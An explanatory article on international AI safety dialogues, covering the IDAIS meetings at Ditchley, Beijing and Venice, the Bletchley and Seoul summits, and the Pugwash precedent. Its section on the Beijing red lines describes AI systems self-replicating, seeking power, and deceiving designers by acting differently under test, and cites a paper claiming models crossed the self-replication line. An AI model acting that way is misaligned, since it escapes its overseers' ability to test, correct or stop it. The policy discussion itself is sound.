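# International dialogues on AI safety: the West Bund Dialogue and comparable forums

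## What an international AI safety dialogue is and what it can change

An international AI safety dialogue is a meeting or series of meetings where people from several countries discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and what to do about them. Governments, scientists and research institutes have convened a growing number since 2023. The best known include the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior Chinese and Western scientists have met since October 2023, and the West Bund Dialogue, which opened in Shanghai in July 2024.

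International AI safety dialogues focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Participants worry that someone will misuse such a model, for instance to build a weapon or attack a computer network. They also worry about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

### Why rivals talk

The United States and China are among the leaders in building these models, and they distrust each other. They still have reasons to talk, the plainest being that the harm would cross borders. If a model built in one country escapes its operators or helps a terrorist, people elsewhere suffer too, so each government has a stake in how careful the other's developers are. The London think tank Chatham House argued in *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) that national rules alone cannot deal with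 such risks. Scientists at the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Venice called AI safety a global public good, economists' term for something whose benefits no country can keep to itself. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces their statement.

Another reason is that each side may skip a burdensome safety measure because it assumes the other will skip it too. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a study for the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggested that public evidence of shared concern among American and Chinese experts could weaken that assumption.

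It also helps that some safety knowledge gives a competitor little advantage. A company that explains how it reports accidents, or which behaviours it forbids in its models, reveals almost nothing that would make a rival's model stronger. But Guest and colleagues acknowledge that insights about making AI safe are closely intertwined with insights about making it powerful, so a detailed technical talk about safety can easily give away how to make AI more powerful. Concepts, definitions and procedures are safer to discuss, and verification may be too. The Venice signatories asked for research into methods that would let a state check a developer's safety claims while protecting private information.

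Chatham House gave the usual case for having scientists lead, which is that they argue from evidence and can admit uncertainty more comfortably than politicians can. Its main precedent was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives governments regular scientific assessments. Gardels goes further and writes that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside can offset the influence of company money and national security. "Disinterested" is generous, since one of the participants he names, Ya-Qin Zhang, is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Chatham House was more guarded, noting that some scientists bring political bias to their work and that politicians can co-opt, reframe or blame expert advice as it suits them.

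### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, as when the American and Chinese governments met to discuss AI in 2024. In Track 1.5 talks, officials attend in an unofficial capacity alongside private experts. American and Chinese specialists have discussed nuclear security in this way. Track 2 talks, such as IDAIS, involve only private experts, who may know ministers well but speak for themselves.

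The boundary between private expert and official is less clear in China than in the United States. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average, citing the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a quasi-governmental body that receives state money and develops frontier models. Such ties can restrict what participants may say, but they can also help ideas from the meeting reach ministers more quickly.

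### How a dialogue is made

A dialogue begins with a convenor, the body that chooses the participants and agenda and usually pays for the event. At the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957, a committee that began with five members picked the venue, the programme and every guest. Attending one year did not entitle anyone to return the next. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, write that this committee carefully engineered the conferences' famous informality.

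Funding can discredit a dialogue as well as sustain it. The Canadian-American industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first Pugwash conference and two later ones. He was also a friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and American critics used the friendship against the scientists until the scientists broke with him. The break hurt their finances. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that the American Pugwash group estimated it needed $50,000 for 1963 and in most years managed on about half that. For AI dialogues, Guest and colleagues recommend foundations with no strong link to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish line on the other country.

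The convenor then chooses participants. According to the IAPS team, good participants understand how hard the problem is, follow the rules, look beyond official positions and have influence in the institutions the dialogue hopes to reach. Inviting third countries makes the event look less like a contest between the United States and China, but it can give the American side more weight. Of the ten countries that had produced the most AI research, India was the only one other than the United States and China that was not a clear American ally. For similar reasons, the team suggested holding the dialogue in Singapore or Switzerland, which both have fairly good relations with Washington and Beijing.

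Most track 2 meetings follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Convenors sometimes keep the guest list secret too. This protects people who could suffer at home for attending, but it makes the meeting somewhat less credible. Paul Berg instead invited journalists to the 1975 Asilomar conference he organised in California, where scientists worked out safety rules for research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from several sources). He later said that the journalists' presence kept the conference from looking like a secretive meeting whose conclusions everybody else had to accept.

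During the meeting, a facilitator tries to keep the discussion from turning into a negotiation. If the whole group is stuck, a smaller one may make more progress. Guest and colleagues cite the example of Indian and Pakistani submariners, whose shared profession might let them break a deadlock between their delegations. Many dialogues then draft a consensus statement, a non-binding text that participants sign, usually in their own names. Drafting is slow; the six-page declaration that Pugwash scientists issued in Vienna in 1958 went through several drafts.

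Follow-up is the least visible step, but the IAPS team expected much of a track 2 dialogue's influence to come from it, through participants' private dealings with their own organisations.

### Four routes from talk to institutions

Talk can change institutions by at least four routes.

**Shared vocabulary.** Some AI safety terms have different nuances in English and Chinese, so two experts may agree on a sentence but mean different things by it. A joint glossary can fix this, and writing one seems to have helped American and Chinese specialists cooperate on nuclear security. Officials who later negotiate can then start from terms both sides understand.

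Dialogues can build personal ties. People who have met several times can call each other in a crisis and are more likely to believe each other. Joseph Rotblat, the British physicist who ran Pugwash for its first decade and a half, became close to Aleksandr Topchiev, a Soviet colleague with direct links to the Kremlin.

Experts at a dialogue can draft rules before any government is ready to, and officials can adopt them when the need arises. For example, the US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from the Asilomar conference, and similar bodies in other countries did the same.

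A meeting may lead to a standing body, such as a secretariat or working group, or to a permanent line of contact. The Pugwash conferences led to a separate Soviet-American study group on disarmament. The Venice signatories called for an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities.

The test of whether a dialogue has changed how any institution behaves is whether it has had a *lasting institutional effect*: a body, rule, budget or standing channel that outlives the meeting and that evidence traces to it. Signatures and friendly press releases show only that people met. A second meeting of the same people counts only if something now obliges or equips them to meet. Timing alone is not enough, since a government that acts a month after a dialogue may have decided to a year before. The best evidence is an official text that cites the dialogue or repeats its wording, followed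 by testimony from the officials who made the decision. A convenor's account of its own success is the weakest evidence.

Asilomar passes this test easily because the rules and their source are both on record. However, by the IAPS team's count, only 12 of its 139 participants came from institutions in countries outside the American alliance system, and half of those 12 were Swiss. Pugwash is a harder case but a closer match for dialogues between Americans and Chinese.

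### Pugwash: the precedent and its evidence

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific went wrong and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, and one crewman died. The following year the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in July 1957 on Eaton's estate in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. By 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference, and in 1995 Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

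Admirers credit the Pugwash conferences with much of nuclear arms control. Historians connect them above all with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Karnofsky, summarising a literature review by the historian Paul Rubinson, reports that people closely involved in both negotiations credited Pugwash directly. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in turning him against nuclear weapons.

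The most sweeping claim came from Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who headed the Soviet group. In a 1972 report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which slides from the physics centre ICTP reproduce in part, he listed six agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who worked with the report in Moscow, writes in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support for his group, which gave him a strong reason to make the list long.

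Scholars have traced the influence of such dialogues most closely in the case of the ABM Treaty. American scientists had come to think that missiles designed to shoot down other missiles were dangerous, even though they seem purely defensive. If one country built them, the other would build more warheads to get through. In a crisis, both sides would also be tempted to strike first, because defences work better against a damaged enemy's retaliation than against a full attack. The Americans took this argument to their Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and at smaller meetings that grew out of it.

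Millionshchikov was one of those who resisted. He argued at the conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964 that the Soviet Union should have missile defences. He later said he had changed his mind privately at a Pugwash meeting that year, and British Pugwash (2025) dates his first public statement against missile defences to the 1969 conference in Sochi. A month after Sochi, American and Soviet officials opened the talks that led to the treaty. It limited each country to two missile defence sites, later one, and stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

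How much of this was Pugwash's doing? Rani, in a 2022 case study that leans heavily on Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, took the story apart link by link:

| Claim about Pugwash and the ABM Treaty | Evidence, as Rani grades it |
|---|---|
| The meetings produced new policy ideas | No positive evidence; the Americans brought the argument with them |
| The meetings changed participants' minds | Strong |
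| Those minds would not have changed otherwise | Weak |
| Participants carried the ideas to their government and changed policy | Weak |
| Participants built relationships across the divide | Strong |

The problem is in the fourth row. Soviet scientists had access to the leadership, but very little evidence survives that they used it to argue against missile defence. The leaders may also have concluded that the technology did not work, in which case they lost almost nothing by giving it up and gained a diplomatic success. Rani thought this about as likely as the explanation that the scientists' advice was decisive, but still counted the episode as a big win for track 2 diplomacy. It might be fairer to say that track 2 diplomacy probably contributed, but that nobody has shown it was necessary.

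The rival explanations are stronger for the 1963 treaty. The public was frightened of fallout, especially after a survey of baby teeth in St. Louis drew attention to radioactive strontium. Pugwash (2025) itself published slides in which the physicist Frank von Hippel describes the treaty as an environmental measure, not an arms control one. Another private go-between, the American Norman Cousins, also carried messages between President Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963.

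Historians also have more general doubts about Pugwash's influence. The discretion that made the conferences possible left a thin record. Pugwash scientists preferred to do business in person or by telephone, and many of the relevant government files remain secret. Insiders, especially Rotblat, wrote much of the early history. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) think that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments make policy, and may have influenced policy directly. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book on the organisation's recent work, call its impact on world politics modest.

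At the Pugwash conferences, the scientists under tighter state control could reach their leaders more easily, a finding closely relevant to talks with China. Evangelista called this a "paradox of state strength". Communist governments chose their delegates for political reliability and questioned them before and after each conference. Western scientists were freer to speak, but their own governments often regarded them with suspicion. Kraft and Sachse conclude that the organisers knowingly accepted this imbalance, because insight into the Kremlin was the most valuable thing they could offer.

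Pugwash fairly clearly meets the test of lasting institutional effect in one respect, because it left a standing organisation that had more than thirty national groups by 1972 and still meets. The ABM Treaty was certainly a lasting rule, but the evidence linking the conferences to it becomes weak when it comes to how the Soviet leadership made its decision.

### What can go wrong

The IAPS study appeared on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened, and was intended for people about to organise AI safety dialogues. The hope was that dialogues would spread concern about AI risk among those able to act on it and lead to deeper cooperation. The study's advice, which nobody had yet tried out on AI, drew on three past cases (Pugwash, Asilomar and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019), handbooks for track 2 diplomacy, and experience of AI governance. The study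 notes that the handbooks mostly concern violent conflicts and that its authors had little direct experience of safety dialogues.

They warned that a dialogue could do harm in three ways. One is that it might excite people about AI more than it worries them, since any argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is also an argument that AI will be extremely powerful. They had repeatedly seen people respond to such arguments by wanting their own group to build it faster. They advised facilitators to keep the discussion on safety and spend little time on military uses, which can lead people to think about winning and losing.

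A dialogue might also damage the reputations of the people who attend. Outsiders may see them as consorting with an adversary, or officials may suspect them of running a private foreign policy. President Lyndon Johnson's administration, for example, kept its distance from Pugwash because it feared opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. Guest and colleagues suggest that participants state clearly that they represent only themselves, that organisers invite people with varied views of the other country, and that third countries take part.

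The remaining danger is that participants will teach each other how to build more powerful systems. That could speed up the race and put dangerous capabilities in more hands, and fear of it could discourage companies from sending staff. The proposed remedies are rules against sharing technical specifics, careful vetting, a preference for conceptual topics and, where their presence adds little, leaving out researchers who work on the most advanced models. The last remedy has a drawback, because those researchers are often best placed to change what their companies do. Those who proposed these remedies thought the extra risk was small, because researchers who want to share such insights can already publish them, and American and Chinese participants are likely to be cautious with each other.

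They also proposed topics for discussion, including government licences for the largest training runs, registers of the chips those runs require, and safety tests before release. For topics concerning individual companies, they drew on a survey of 51 experts, 98% of whom agreed that leading AI developers should assess risks before releasing a powerful model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it. The survey seemed to include only experts in the West, and the paper suggested that a dialogue would be a good place to discuss whether Chinese experts would agree.

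## Scientists' dialogues in Ditchley, Beijing and Venice, 2023–2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which four scientists started in October 2023, are the nearest AI equivalent of the Pugwash conferences. Two of the founders, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The other two are Stuart Russell, who leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, the former Baidu president, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. IDAIS had met five times by 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Three of those meetings took place in 2023 and 2024, and the second and third each took up questions that the previous one had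 left open.

### Organisers and money

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, organised and ran the first meeting. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists its partners as CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts private discussions about the future of democratic societies. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped develop the event, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. Heide also wrote the IAPS study with two co-authors, so IDAIS is a fair test of that study's advice.

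The Safe AI Forum began as a project inside FAR.AI, which handled its money and legal affairs. It had become a separate non-profit by May 2025, when *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced that FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had joined the forum's board. Each later meeting also had a local partner. In Beijing it was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the quasi-governmental developer, and in Venice it was the Berggruen Institute, a think tank whose billionaire founder, Nicolas Berggruen, owns the building where the scientists met.

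All the known grants came from American foundations. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* lists two grants totaling $1,167,513. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for IDAIS in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, too late to fund the first three meetings. The Safe AI Forum says it takes no money from corporate AI labs. Neither CHAI nor FAR.AI named a funder when they announced the Ditchley meeting.

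This roughly fits the IAPS advice to rely on non-partisan foundations. But Open Philanthropy, the main known funder, made its grants under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, so it already took the danger seriously, as the scientists did.

### Who took part

The table counts signatories by the country of their institution.

| | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Beijing | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
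| Dates | 18–20 October 2023 | 10–11 March 2024 | 5–8 September 2024 |
| Signatories | 19 | 24 | Just over 30 |
| China | 4 | 13 | About 12 |
| United States | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Elsewhere | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Companies building large AI models | None | ByteDance, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Zhipu AI |

The Ditchley dates come from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The signatories released their text only on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit.

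Most participants at Ditchley were academic computer scientists. The others included Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto, and Sana Khareghani, who had run the British government's Office for AI. Karine Perset of the OECD signed the statement without giving her post.

The Beijing meeting had a Chinese majority and more people from business. The signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner ByteDance; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner who had spent a decade at Google, joined the series at this meeting. Nobody from an American or European AI company signed.

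Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American developer Anthropic, partly filled that gap in Venice. The Venice signatories also included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sebastian Hallensleben, chair of the European committee that writes technical standards for AI. Ong Chen Hui, a serving official at Singapore's media and technology regulator, signed too, so "track 2" does not perfectly describe the third meeting.

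### Ditchley: a general call

The Ditchley signatories worried that terrorists might use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control. They added that even a system that did what its designers wanted could weaken existing institutions. They thought these dangers together might threaten humanity's existence within decades.

Their boldest demand was that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that governments fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The statement gives no calculation for the figure, which may not have originated in the dialogue. On 24 October, between the meeting and the statement's release, a separate group of researchers published a paper in which they also asked for a third, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported.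 Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang put their names to both the statement and the paper, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy.

The other recommendations were about what governments should know. Developers would have to register any model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies. Governments would monitor large data centres and track accidents, and independent auditors would check each frontier developer's security and the safety of its models. For China, the proposal meant extending an existing system. Concordia AI pointed out that the country already required companies to register algorithms and pass security reviews, but that these rules did not focus on the risks of frontier AI.

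The signatories also wanted governments to define red lines, though the text did not name any. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross these lines. Russell said, "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems."

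CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the statement in English and Chinese, with some differences between the two. In the English version, AI "may" pose an existential risk, while the Chinese verb is closer to "will". In both, developers must satisfy regulators that their systems are safe, but the Chinese adds that they do so to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds more like licensing. The English text calls AI safety a "global public good", while the Chinese phrase means only a common interest of the world. By Venice, the Chinese version used the economists' term for a public good. This is a small change, but shared vocabulary of this kind probably takes more than one meeting to develop.

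### Beijing: five red lines

The second meeting supplied the missing list of five red lines, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories said they would add more at future dialogues, but did not say exactly how anyone would recognise a breach. This is fairly easy to work out for some of the lines and very hard for others.

**Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build a new system that is equally or more capable, unless people explicitly approve and help. Testers can check for copying by putting a model on an isolated network and seeing whether it can start a working copy of itself on another machine. Improvement is harder to judge because developers use AI tools in their own research, and someone must decide how much human help is enough.

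**Power seeking.** The signatories said that no system should act to "unduly" increase its power and influence. Records of what the system did would show a violation, for instance if it acquired money, computing power or access rights that its task did not require. The signatories did not define "unduly", so it is unclear which increases the rule forbids.

**Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers can estimate the increase by giving two groups the same harmless but related task and letting only one group use the model. Regulators would still have to decide how large an increase is "substantial".

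**Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss or similar harm. Testers can use a replica of a real network to see whether a model can break in without help, but they have to estimate the damage it would have caused. After a real attack, investigators would need to establish that no human had directed it.

**Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines. A model that hid its abilities would make every other test worthless. Testers can compare how a model behaves when it appears to be under test and when it does not, but they could not distinguish a perfectly deceptive model from a safe one.

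The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a laboratory test could reveal a breach before anyone suffers harm, but people may notice a breach of the line on power seeking only afterwards, because that line forbids an action. When the World Economic Forum (2025) wrote about red lines a year later, referring to the Beijing statement, its examples were self-replication, breaking into computers and help with weapons of mass destruction, which are easier to test for than power seeking.

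A ban on an ability is also very strict. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* mentions a 2024 Chinese paper, *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. According to the paper, models crossed the first line in the same year the scientists drew it. Under the Ditchley text, the operators should have immediately shut down those models and every copy, but neither statement obliged anyone to do so.

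Because a breach would be difficult to prove, the signatories proposed putting the burden of proof on developers. A developer would have to show through rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs that its model would not cross a red line, rather than a regulator having to show that the model was dangerous. The signatories also wanted scientists to develop the necessary tests before there was a serious risk of a breach.

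They proposed using trade to make governments adopt such rules. Each country would register its most powerful models and their training runs, and would write rules that met a global standard. International auditors would check those rules, and a country that failed would lose access to the world market. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua governance scholar who signed, made a similar comparison with civil aviation in an interview a week later. He suggested that countries agree globally on a few minimum safety rules, such as those against losing control of AI, and deal with ordinary social harms at home.

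On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI. The officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by FAR.AI, a host of the meeting. The *Financial Times*, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". Their presence suggests at least that the Chinese government did not object to the meeting.

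### Venice: ways to enforce them

Six months later the scientists met at the Casa dei Tre Oci in Venice to discuss how governments could enforce the red lines set in Beijing. They drafted a text in the first part of the meeting and then presented it to policymakers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals.

Under the proposal on **emergency preparedness**, each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI accidents. The authority would keep a register of powerful models, require developers to disclose information about them, and set tripwires, warning signs that trigger an agreed response. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures.

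Under the proposal, a developer that discovered its new model could copy itself onto outside servers would report this to its own government's authority. That authority would warn its counterparts abroad, and all of them would follow a plan written in advance. No such plan existed in 2024. In a *New York Times* report reprinted by Portside's *Sunday Science*, Hadfield asked, "Who are you going to call?" According to the report, the scientists wanted governments to be able to exchange warnings without companies having to reveal trade secrets to competitors.

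The new body would again rely mainly on the threat of denying access to markets. That threat works only if the countries with the largest markets carry it out, and those include the United States and China, the two countries the body would most need to restrain. The signatories also did not say whether the body would be part of the United Nations, an omission Futurism complained about.

The **safety assurance framework** is a system of graded checks. Below each red line, experts would set an early-warning threshold, a level of ability suggesting that a model may be close to crossing the line. For self-replication, this might be the ability to complete most but not all of the necessary steps. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a *safety case*, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific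 community that the design is safe. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already write such documents.

The signatories wanted safety cases because tests alone give only a rough picture of a model. A model that behaves safely in every test could still do something dangerous later. Independent auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records. Above the threshold, a state could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

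Checks would continue after release, because models interact with users and with each other in ways that are hard to predict. Automatic checks could shut a model down if somebody used it in conditions its safety case did not cover. The signatories suggested giving AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public, like the one doctors have. National frameworks could differ, provided states recognised each other's.

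The proposal on independent verification addresses how Washington could trust that a Chinese developer has passed its checks, and how Beijing could trust the same of an American one. It would create international funds, paid for by many governments and philanthropists, to develop ways of checking such claims without exposing secrets. States would first use these methods to check what developers told them. Later they might use them to check each other, including their declarations of large training runs.

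The signatories listed outside audits, software that keeps a record of what developers do, and mechanisms built into AI chips. A chip that recorded how much computing it had done, for instance, could help an inspector confirm the size of a training run without seeing the model. Much of this technology still had to be invented, so the proposal is for research. This gap is the plan's weak point, because rival states are unlikely to accept the other two proposals for long if neither can tell whether the other is cheating.

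### From call to enforcement

Read in order, the texts move from a general appeal to a list of prohibitions and then to machinery for enforcing them.

| | Ditchley | Beijing | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Wanted, but not named | Five named | Beijing's lines, with earlier warning thresholds |
| Registration | Models above a capability threshold | Training runs as well as models | A minimum duty that an international body oversees |
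| Proof of safety | To the regulator's satisfaction | Tests, guarantees or proofs | A safety case, open to independent audit |
| Main sanction | Shutdown of the system and all copies | Loss of market access | Loss of market access |
| Money for safety | At least a third of AI research budgets | At least a third | A "significant fraction" |

Several ideas that seem to have originated in Venice, such as independent audits, were already in the Ditchley text. Some demands had also softened by Venice. At Ditchley the scientists wanted developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators during training, but in Venice they wrote only that states "could" require expert approval before further training.

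The demand for a third of research budgets also seems to have softened, although two versions of the Venice text are in circulation. The version Gardels published sets a third as the eventual target for the new funds, while the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has "significant fraction". Both apply the target to international funds, and neither repeats the earlier demand that each developer commit a fixed share of its own budget.

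### Consensus among the concerned

The statements are not binding. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* makes this point about Zhipu AI and ByteDance, which promised no safety measures when their executives signed in Beijing. Signatories also sometimes depart from the text in their own remarks. HongJiang Zhang, BAAI's founding chairman, signed at both Ditchley and Beijing, where the signatories called for at least a third of research spending to go to safety. Later in March 2024 he called for at least 10 or 15%. Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four convenors, had also proposed less than a third.

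The organisers never expected signatures to bind institutions. Guest and colleagues, including Heide, recommend telling participants how little influence some of the others may have at home. Otherwise, a participant whose company ignores the agreed text may seem to have acted in bad faith. They also argue that a published statement can point people who are already worried towards specific next steps. The meetings with officials in Beijing and Venice were a way to get the text to people who could act on it. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements in making policy. He is a convenor, so the claim needs support from the governments themselves.

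The consensus may mean less because the participants already agreed. Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing meeting, described "remarkable agreement" there, but this is less remarkable given how the organisers chose participants. At least eight people signed all three statements, and six of the Venice signatories worked for the Safe AI Forum, FAR.AI or the Berggruen Institute. The lists also omit anyone who attended but disagreed and declined to sign. The Venice statement includes little explanation of the danger, perhaps because the participants needed no convincing. Futurism found it rather vague about what the risks were and how they might arise.

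The organisers chose such people deliberately. The IAPS study recommends participants who want to solve the problem under discussion. A group that agrees there is a danger can spend its time on what to do about it. Two days of argument about whether AI is dangerous would probably not have produced safety cases and early-warning thresholds. According to the study, inviting the same people back builds trust among them but leaves less room for newcomers.

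Concordia AI thought it notable that Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance had signed in Beijing, since neither had previously expressed major concern about the risks of frontier AI. Zhipu AI's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, but nobody from ByteDance did. Concordia AI also judged that Xue Lan and HongJiang Zhang made probably their strongest public statements on AI safety in the weeks after the Beijing meeting. HongJiang Zhang had already signed the Ditchley warning about existential risk, so the meeting may have made it easier for him to speak out rather than changed his mind.

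## The first government summits and official talks, 2023–2024

Governments began meeting about frontier AI around the same time as the IDAIS scientists. Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and Britain ran the next one in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. A week before the Seoul summit, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI. China signed the Bletchley declaration but none of the texts that governments agreed in Seoul.

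### Bletchley Park

About 150 ministers, executives, academics and campaigners attended the British summit. When the UK government (2023) announced the declaration, it stressed that both the United States and China had taken part.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) makes the case for including China only in general terms. It reports that many participants agreed frontier risks required countries to look beyond their traditional groupings and cooperate with others whose views and interests might differ. China was the obvious example because it was one of the world's two biggest AI powers, and a shared account of frontier risk would have had a large gap without it.

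Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration on the first day. The countries included India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Ukraine, and New Zealand joined a year later. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns that people could deliberately misuse frontier AI models, and that "unintended issues of control" could arise if the models don't do what their makers intended. The signatories worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said developers of the most powerful models had a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe, including by testing them.

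The signatories gave no figures, and the only date they mentioned was 2024, when they hoped to meet again. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to base policies on it, but accepted that those policies might differ with national circumstances. Signing did not require a government to change anything at home, which probably helps explain why so many signed.

Participants discussed bolder ideas without adopting them. Some suggested that governments should presume certain models dangerous until proven safe, which is close to what the IDAIS scientists had asked for at Ditchley. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or wanted AI in critical infrastructure to have an infallible off-switch. The chair's summary does not attribute these ideas to anyone, so it is not evidence that the scientists' statement influenced the discussion.

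### The safety institutes and the scientific report

On the second day a smaller group discussed how to test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, together with American and European companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral AI. The list includes no Chinese official or company.

The governments in this group accepted a growing responsibility for making sure that outsiders test the frontier models built in their countries before and after release. They planned to develop common methods, lend each other staff and, where it was safe, share results with the countries where a company would release its model. They would work with other governments that had "aligned interests", a phrase that allowed them to exclude China.

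As its contribution to this plan, Britain launched the first AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Its first task was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024. The American government announced its own institute at the time of the summit, according to TIME, and by May 2024 Japan and Singapore had institutes too.

The other lasting product of Bletchley was a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of IDAIS, to chair the group that would write it. An advisory panel was to include representatives of the participating countries, which gave China a claim to a seat. The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, later known as the International AI Safety Report, came out in interim form in time for the Seoul summit. The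 final version was due before a third summit, in France in February 2025.

The evidence that Bletchley had a lasting institutional effect is stronger for the report than for the British institute. All the countries present welcomed the plan for a report, and the chair's summary records the agreement to support it and the commission to Bengio. The institute was Britain's own project. Britain could have created it without a summit, and Bletchley may only have been a good time to announce it. The summit may have mattered more for the institutes that followed, because the governments in the testing session had said they planned to invest in public testing.

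### Seoul: two government texts without China

In Seoul the leaders met by video on the first day, and their ministers met on the second. Leaders representing ten countries and the European Union, the same group as in the Bletchley testing session, agreed the Seoul Declaration. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the declaration, its annex and the ministers' statement.

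The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, a broader agenda than Bletchley's. They also committed to protecting democratic values and human rights. In the annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, they said they wanted a network of safety institutes "among key partners". Its members might share information about models, track accidents and write tests together.

The ministers' statement had more signatories, 27 countries and the European Union, but China did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had supported the Bletchley declaration, did not sign either, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The published text gives no reason for China's absence.

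The ministers were much more specific than the Bletchley signatories had been. They said a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without explicit human approval. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France.

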